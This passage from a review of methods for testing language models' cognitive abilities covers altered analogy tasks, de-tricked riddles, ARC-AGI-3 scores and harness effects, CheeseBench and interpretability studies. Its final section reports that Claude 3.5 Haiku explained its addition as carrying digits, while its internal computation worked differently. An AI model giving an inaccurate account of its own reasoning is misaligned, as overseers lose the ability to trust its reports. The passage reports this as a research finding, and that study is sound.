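Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected performance, which is evidence that the models were not relying on familiar number sequences. Moving the gap lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, although GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in all nine cases. A model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but a gap in the middle requires it to supply something earlier. The models seem to have had a real but narrow ability to continue a pattern, and a score on the original problems alone would have made that ability look broader.

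In the other set, the task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. If order made no difference, the chance that all five discrepancies would go the same way is 1 in 16. That is weak evidence by itself, but Webb and colleagues' data showed a similar bias, and people scored 78% in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the third story sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The drop in people's scores suggests that the original wording had helped them too, and with 18 stories the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

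### Children with the same puzzles

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) made the human comparison more demanding by including children aged 7 to 9. People and models attempted the same five simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet and with a list of symbols such as * @ % !. The models received the names of the Greek letters instead of the letters themselves. They also received a record of their earlier questions and answers, so that they could learn during the test as people could.

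| Subjects | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet, but 19 points lower on puzzles with the same structure that used symbols. Testing with only the Latin alphabet would have given the wrong ranking for new alphabets.

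To find which part of the skill was missing, Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models directly for the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, so trouble with this step can't fully explain why its analogies got worse. Llama had trouble with the symbols in both tasks, so the explanation is more plausible for that model. Averaging the models' results would have hidden this difference.

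Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, so the models could not work anything out in writing. All of these letter-string results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The failure rates measure how those models performed when answering immediately, so they are a poor guide to later models that reason at length first.

### When the altered item is simply harder

Counting is an example of an added demand, a difficulty unrelated to the skill a test is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied such demands in several other tasks. One question asks for the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. A tester can ask a model to produce the answer, or can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. The model needs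 to solve the same problem either way, but producing the answer demands more of it.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models scored lower when the test method was more demanding, and that the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. They compared ways of asking questions rather than rewriting the questions, but their finding makes both failures and improvements on rewritten questions ambiguous. If a larger model does better on shuffled alphabets, it may be better at analogies or only better at handling an awkward format.

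Researchers usually give the same items to a human control group. If people do as well on the altered items as on the originals, the alteration hasn't made the problem harder in general. The model's change in score can then be compared with the human change. GPT-4o lost 37 points between the Latin alphabet and the symbols while adults gained one, so the 38-point difference has to come from something specific to the model.

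This does not show that the 38 points measure a missing skill, because some demands burden a model but not a person, and a control group of people can't reveal them. Reading a string of unusual tokens may be one such demand. Testers also need to check whether the model itself can meet the suspected demand, as Lewis and Mitchell did by asking for neighbouring letters, or remove the demand and see whether the score recovers, as Webb and colleagues did with code. Lewis and Mitchell also printed an alphabet in every question, even when it was the ordinary one, so the extra text can't explain why the models did worse with the altered alphabets.

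### Improbable answers

Training can also affect how a model performs on items it has never seen. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argue that training language models to predict text still influences how they behave when they are given a different task. For example, a model makes more errors when the correct answer is an improbable string of words, even if the task is otherwise the same.

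Suppose a model has to decode a message written by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and the true message is "the cat sat on the mug". The coded letters favour "mug" over "mat" by 20 to 1, but "mat" is 100 times as common at the end of that sentence (the numbers are invented). If the model weighs both kinds of evidence, the odds are 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, in favour of "mat", which is the wrong word. The same process would have decoded an ordinary sentence correctly.

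A shuffled alphabet changes the question, but it also makes the correct answer a less familiar string, and either change might lower the score. Testers therefore also need to control for how familiar the answer is. This problem differs from memorising test items, and it would remain even if the training data contained no part of the test. Stevenson and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. The models had no trouble with rules that only repeated a character, whatever the alphabet. With symbols, all of them had trouble going backwards or skipping a place, though some could still find the next symbol. Stevenson and colleagues connect this to training that rewards predicting what comes next.

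A model that favours probable answers may still have the skill being tested. People can reason, even though they too do it better with familiar material. A tester could estimate how much of a model's drop in score comes from improbable answers by comparing its results on altered items whose answers happen to be ordinary words with its results on altered items whose answers are nonsense.

### Stories about what someone believes

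Psychologists often test people's mindreading, also called *theory of mind*, with a story about a false belief. Anna puts her book in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves it to a cupboard. Someone who keeps track of Anna's beliefs will expect her to look for it in the drawer.

Michal Kosinski claimed that large language models could now solve problems of this kind. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed when he altered the stories slightly. Nearly all of the many published versions have the same answer, the place where the object used to be, and a model could learn to give that answer by habit. If the cupboard and the drawer are made of clear glass and stand in front of Anna when she returns, she can see where the book is, so the habitual answer is wrong. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in the later literature in *Assessing mentalization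 in humans and large language models*, with models often doing as well as people or better on the standard stories but failing at simple modifications of them.

The glass version needs its own control, because a model might understand that people believe what they see but overlook the word "glass", or fail to work out how it affects what Anna can see. Asking whether Anna can see the book would help to distinguish these failures from a memorised answer. A model that says she can see it, but that she will look in the empty drawer, is much more likely to be repeating the usual ending.

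In a 2025 review, Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman trace part of the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether a model with a theory of mind should only behave as people do or should also reach its answers by the same kind of computation. Altered stories mainly test behaviour. If a model answers every altered story correctly, its success doesn't depend on the standard plot, but it might still reach its answers quite differently from a person.

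Sohail and colleagues replaced stories with games against an opponent that reacts to the subject. In their inspection game, the subject plays an employee who can work or shirk, and the opponent plays an employer who can inspect or not. Shirking benefits the employee only when the employer does not inspect. The opponent was a program that took into account how its choices would influence the employee over 150 rounds. Some of the models also played with instructions to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

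| Model | Average payoff, ordinary instructions | Average payoff, predicting first | Predictions of the employer's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, earned about as much as the human players, with no significant difference. The other combinations earned less. The payoffs alone are weak evidence of theory of mind, though Sohail and colleagues see signs of it in the models' choices. Gemini and DeepSeek earned far more under the new instructions but predicted the employer no better than chance. They may have gained by becoming harder to exploit. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, and a player can change often without thinking about the opponent.

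The results from rock-paper-scissors are harder to explain in this way. The subjects faced three programmed opponents that reasoned to different depths, and GPT-5 adapted to them and did better than people. A player who chose at random would break even against all three in the long run, so to win consistently a player had to exploit the opponent's pattern to some extent. Sohail and colleagues also renamed the three moves J, Q and Z, because language models have biases towards the usual names. However, a player can exploit a pattern of moves without attributing beliefs to the opponent, just as a chimpanzee might follow a rule about a rival's behaviour.

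### Putting things in order

Animal researchers have a well-tried test that separates an inference from a history of reward. An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The researchers then present B and D together for the first time. If the animal has put the five items in order, it will choose B. Researchers call this *transitive inference*.

B and D make a better test pair than A and E. During training, A was always the right choice and E never was, so an animal that merely prefers whatever has been right more often will choose A over E without any inference. B and D were each right in one of their two pairs, so this preference would not favour either one. The experimenter also has to balance the amount and order of practice, or one of the two may still have a stronger history of reward.

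*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists *Principles of animal cognition for LLM evaluations*, by Rane and colleagues, among works that bring the methods of cognitive science to AI. Rane and colleagues use transitive inference as their case study, which suits the purpose because a language model can get the answer in many other ways. A model told that a whale is heavier than a horse and a horse is heavier than a mouse can use what it already knows to say that the whale is heavier than the mouse. The tester can prevent this by replacing the animals with invented names. The tester also has to shuffle the sentences, because if they always run from heaviest to lightest, the model can pick whichever name came first. Each change removes one way to succeed without the inference but should have little effect on a subject that really puts the items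 in order.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) also tested more recent models on rewritten items. It took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is possible because Monday is the next day.

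They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles | Looked for a trick in genuine riddles | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so the changes evidently did not make the riddles harder in general, but all nine models did worse on them. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered versions, the answer used an invented trick that the question no longer needed.

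The best evidence that memory was responsible comes from a completion test like the one that revealed Qwen's familiarity with MATH-500. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, the models completed up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memorisation would have this effect because the remembered answer is right for the original but wrong for the altered version. Differences in general ability can't easily explain the pattern, since a more able model should do better on both.

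The models in Fascendini and colleagues' study responded to the change in the riddles, though less than people did. When there was no trick, the models looked for one 33 percentage points less often, compared with 52 points for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal answer on most of the altered riddles and got 91% of all the questions right. These figures do not support a conclusion as strong as the study's, which is that the models do not evaluate what a question requires.

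The conditions were also unequal, because people had no time limit while the models answered without the extended reasoning that many of them can do. A person who gave the first answer that came to mind might also name the horse. The results show that strong models from the first half of 2026 could still be misled by a familiar form when they answered at once. Repeating the test with extended reasoning switched on would show whether they can correct the mistake, which matters because developers often credit that reasoning for their models' best results.

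Human answers aren't always a suitable standard. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments. In the text-based experiments, the best models' average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while one half of the human sample accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half. But many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, had no right answer, so a model that answers them differently from people is less like a person but not necessarily less skilled.

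Rewritten items also lose their value over time. Once researchers publish a set of altered riddles, it can end up in training data like any other test. Shuffled alphabets are easier to replace, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10^26 orders. But a developer can write a program that generates shuffled alphabets and train a model on thousands of the resulting puzzles. Another shuffled alphabet then gives that model a new puzzle of a familiar kind, and a tester who wants an unfamiliar kind needs a different alteration.

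## Tasks that must be learned during the test

If a model has already trained on thousands of shuffled alphabets, a tester can't remove the effects of that practice. The tester can instead discount earlier training by measuring how quickly a subject learns a new skill, whatever skills it already has. To do this, the tester sets a task without explaining its rules and records how much experience the subject needs before it succeeds.

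### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns to do well across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it received and how far it had to go beyond that experience. With some details left out, his formula is:

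intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The three quantities in the fraction are shares of the information in a solution to the task.

- *Priors* are the share the system already has when it starts.
- *Experience* is the share it picks up through practice. Repeating a situation that has nothing more to teach adds nothing.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share missing from the simplest program that handles all the practice situations.

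In CoinRun, running right and dodging obstacles solves every practice level and every new level from the same generator. The generalisation difficulty is therefore close to zero, and a system earns almost no credit for solving the new levels.

Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 (all numbers are invented). The first starts with 0.1 of the information and gains 0.3 through practice, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second starts with 0.5 and gains 0.1, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.0. The second system needed a third of the practice, but its intelligence score is lower because it started with more of the information.

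Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general procedure can find. A tester can only approximate the formula, by choosing tasks that are roughly equally unfamiliar to all subjects and comparing how much experience each subject needs to learn them.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also leaves out what a system has already mastered. A pilot who took twenty years to learn to fly well can still fly well. Learning speed is therefore evidence of an ability to learn, but a slow learner may still have the skill that a navigation or memory test is meant to measure.

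### New to the developers as well

Chollet also requires that test tasks be new to the system's developers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program but still be of a familiar kind to Evans, who had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the code. Chollet attributes such successes to the developers.

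François Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered *developer-aware generalisation*. This definition includes the developers as part of the system, so anything they knew about the test counts as prior knowledge. For example, the hand-written agent that followed food colours in the Animal-AI Olympics had never trained on anything, so every test was new to it, but its programmers knew what food looked like in the arena.

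The requirement also applies to evolution, which prepares animals somewhat as developers prepare machines. Chollet points out that people today can handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A model has to find out for itself what winning involves, what the controls do and which object it is moving.

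At each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It then presses one of a few keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The designers tried to limit useful prior knowledge to what everyone knows, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They used no letters, digits or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, but tolerated lucky wins in tutorial levels.

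Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It had concluded that developers trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks, so it made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a system can get a perfect score on them without learning anything.

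Many academic researchers have to use the public games anyway. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its agent on all 25 because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning competitor found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap so that one very quick solution can't dominate. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first.

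Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of a five-level game, using the same number of actions as the human baseline on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%. A model that finished every level with five times the baseline number of actions, the most the testers allow, would score only 4%. A low score can therefore come from a model that wins slowly or one that hardly ever wins.

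*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the action count includes actions that even an expert would need. Suppose a level takes 25 actions for someone who already knows it, a new human player takes 40 and a model takes 30. The model took 25% fewer actions than the new player, but only a third as many beyond the minimum (5 instead of 15). The ARC Prize Foundation estimates these minimums for some comparisons but doesn't subtract them when it calculates the score.

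The human action counts may also overstate how much experience people needed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and they earned a bonus for each game they solved, however many actions they used. The bonus gave them no reason to limit their actions, so a person may press a key just to see what happens, while a model can reason at length before every move without penalty.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people solved each game completely, not that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

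### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the first published scores were all below 1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview highest at 0.37%. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten human players. The April revision used the median instead, which is less demanding, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

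EconoTimes (2026) still gave these two figures on 28 October. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, but the results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) come from other benchmarks.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The disagreement over harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

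OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games.

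The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. In early testing, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while working on a few other public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids well enough to play and that the benefit of engineered harnesses didn't carry over to unfamiliar games. (The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims, on the contrary, that perception governs results on ARC-AGI-3.)

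OpenAI's settings were different because they contained no strategy for the games. Chollet accepted this distinction. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers clearly report the settings and costs.

The foundation then tested Astra on the semi-private games in both ways. Its standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The "Provider Adapter" preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

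| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The amount the harness adds ranges from 36 to 81 points, because reasoning effort greatly affects scores with the standard harness but hardly affects them with the adapter. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because, with hidden reasoning switched off, it wrote more of its thoughts into the notes that the harness kept.

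TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used the harness. Without it, Astra scored 62.7%, which is the like-for-like comparison with Sol's 7.8%. The harness can't account for all of Astra's advantage, because Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings on easier games.

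OpenAI holds that every evaluation measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings customers use. The foundation considers the two figures to be measures of different things. It uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve the games with it. The adapter results show how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

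If the question is whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, the 99.9% is the fairer figure. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter removes an obstacle they didn't face. If the ability being tested includes deciding what to write down and using those notes to keep track of a long task, the figure without the adapter is better evidence, because the adapter does some of that work for Astra.

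A harness can supply more than memory. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the company's software, compared with the official 30.16%. The two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. The foundation also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. The foundation treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

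A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the model, its training and its harness together. Separating their effects would require testing different combinations, as with algorithms and curricula. The foundation's table compares combinations of harness and reasoning effort for one model, but outsiders can't vary how OpenAI trained Astra.

### A better learner or a practised one?

Astra scored 62.7% less than six months after the best model had scored 0.50%. Newer models may be better at learning unfamiliar games in general. Their developers may also have trained them on many similar games, since anyone could generate more by studying the format and the 25 public games. Harlow's monkeys learned new problems after a single try because they had already solved hundreds like them.

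The action count can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only the experience part of Chollet's formula. In the invented example above, the system that already knew half the solution would have used fewer actions and earned the higher score. The foundation relies on the novelty of its private games to keep prior knowledge low. This protects better against memorised solutions than against habits that work across the whole genre.

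The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of such habits from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, though his games can't show what data Anthropic used.

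ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Stronger reasoning and familiar rules could each explain part of the lead, because training on many kinds of game may provide both.

The foundation's strongest evidence for Astra is that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement. But according to TNW, Astra only matched its predecessor on an index of other tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. A large gain in general learning ability might have raised that score too, although those tests contain few tasks that a model must learn from scratch.

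The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the results impressive but thinks the key question is how robustly Astra can model a new game.

Pairs of games that look alike but follow different rules could help show whether a model learns the rules during the test or relies on knowledge of the genre. For example, touching a wall might stop the player in one game, as is usual, and send the player to the opposite side in the other. A model that relies on knowledge of the genre should do well in the first game and waste moves in the second. A good general learner might also start by assuming that walls stop the player, but it should drop that assumption after a move or two.

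### Rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine classic rodent experiments into small worlds drawn with text characters. The experiments include mazes, a chamber with levers, and a shuttle box, in which the animal must move to the other side when a signal warns of a shock.

Every task used the same prompt. It told the model to maximise its reward and gave general advice, such as tracking its position and testing hypotheses, but didn't reveal the goal. By default, the model saw its last five observations and actions, chose up to eight actions at a time and could keep 500 characters of notes about what it had learned.

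| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with public weights | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

Bugaud's conclusion that the best models match or exceed the rodent reference rests on estimates, because no rodent took these tests. He estimated the animals' success rates from published learning curves, after converting measures such as path length and number of errors into success or failure, and describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised regularly, while sedentary rats reached about 53%. The animals' rates are also for performance after several training sessions, whereas each model had a single run.

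The models' scores are biased upward because Bugaud showed each task in three visual layouts and counted only the model's best layout for that task. The leading commercial models had ten attempts per layout in most cases. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 70% in every layout would score about 82% on average, with the extra 12 points due to chance. Bugaud says that using only the standard layout lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, possibly below the rodent estimate.

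Some tasks also stopped being tests of learning when they were converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a rat has to find a platform hidden under the water and remember where it was. In the text version, a visible symbol marks the platform, so a simple program that heads for the symbol succeeds every time. These experiments are also among the best known in psychology, so they aren't new to a model's developers. Even without instructions, a model may recognise an eight-armed maze and have learned in training what rats are supposed to do in it.

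The radial maze results are more informative. In the maze layout where it did best, Opus 4.7 collected the food from all the baited arms in every attempt, while the best open-weight model did so in 10%. Bugaud takes this as evidence that this type of network can keep track of visited arms. The order reversed on the shuttle box, where one open-weight model succeeded 95% of the time and most of the leading commercial models only 10% to 40%. A simple program that stored the value of each action in a table reached 100% on this task, so success requires little more than linking actions to rewards.

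Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average also varied widely with the interface settings, from 20% to 57%. It did better when it could see only its last observation than when it could see ten, although there were few attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had improved on ARC-AGI-3 when it could retain more, so the same memory setting may help one model and hinder another.

The main results also average success over all attempts, so they don't show whether a model improved with practice. Animal researchers plot performance trial by trial for this reason. A model that starts at chance and then improves has learned something during the test, whereas one that succeeds on its first attempt probably learned the solution beforehand or got it from the map.

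## Evidence from stated rules and internal mechanisms

Two subjects can give the same right answers by different methods. Suppose a puzzle shows three coloured cells in a row, with each colour coded as a number, and the solver has to name the colour in the middle. For the row 2 5 8, one solver takes the middle cell and answers 5. Another sorts the numbers and takes the second smallest, which is also 5. Both solvers score the same as long as the numbers run in order, but on the row 5 2 8 the first will answer 2 and the second will still answer 5.

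Testers who suspect the sorting rule can add rows like 5 2 8. If they haven't thought of that rule, they can ask the solvers how they got their answers or, if a solver is a neural network, examine its calculation.

### Asking for the rule

Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule much like this one for a puzzle in ConceptARC, a collection that *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced. Each puzzle centres on a simple concept, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

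In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these test grids to three models that could run code. They asked the models for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. They compared the results with answers that people had given in an earlier study.

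| | Grids right | Intended rule, when the grid was right | Unintended rule that fitted | Rule that didn't fit | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Leaving out the unclassifiable rules raises the human figure for intended rules to 91.1%.

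In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid, so a tester who saw only the grid would have concluded that Claude understood the idea of a middle.

Extra test grids don't always expose such a rule. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the shape that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. This often works because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one. A square with 4 of its 16 cells covered fills 75% of its box, while an uncovered square fills all of it. The rule would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle, but it would fail if a small cross lay on top of the square. It would pick the cross, which fills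 only 5 of the 9 cells in its box, or about 56%.

Judging the models by their stated rules also changes how they compare. O3 got 21 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but each model stated the intended rule for about 57% of all grids, including those it got wrong. Claude more often stated the intended rule but then failed to apply it or gave the answer in the wrong format.

The comparison with people is less secure. If none of the unclassifiable human rules was the intended one, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have sorted the colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if given numbers, which nobody has tested. Their main argument doesn't depend on this comparison, only on models often producing a correct grid without the intended rule.

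### A right rule and a wrong grid

When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores fell sharply. O3 got 29.2% of the grids right, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. All three stated the intended rule more often than they got the grid right, o3 for 40.0% of the grids, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%.

The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. A model might correctly state that the top and bottom objects should disappear, but then draw the remaining objects on a grid with one row too few. It would get no credit, although it had understood the puzzle. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported that GPT-4 did substantially worse on ConceptARC with images than with text. Without stated rules, either poor reasoning or poor visual perception could plausibly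 have explained such a result.

### Reading a network and changing it

Stated rules are useful only if they describe what the solver did. With a network, researchers can check this more directly.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Probing* means trying to read a piece of information from them. To find out whether a maze agent's activations contain the distance to the nearest wall, a researcher records them in many places where she knows the distance. She then looks for weights w and a constant b that make this formula as accurate as possible:

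estimated distance = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations. Researchers often measure the fit with R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

A probe that fits well shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it. The agent's camera image includes the colour of the walls, so a probe could probably read it from the first few layers, even if the colour doesn't affect which way the agent turns.

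*Intervention* means changing the activations and watching what the network does. If the researcher changes the activations that represent wall colour and the agent starts turning differently, the agent was using them. A change can also alter behaviour by damaging the network, so in the best interventions the researcher predicts a particular new behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

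The researchers first built an approximate copy of the network out of *features*, components that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. In this copy, they found evidence that Haiku used both routes at once. They then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If Haiku had relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced that answer.

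### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two main paths running side by side:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and concludes that the sum is somewhere near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit. It uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

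The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found the same two paths active in that conversation, and nothing that matched this description. In their account, Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people write, and separately developed its own method of adding during training.

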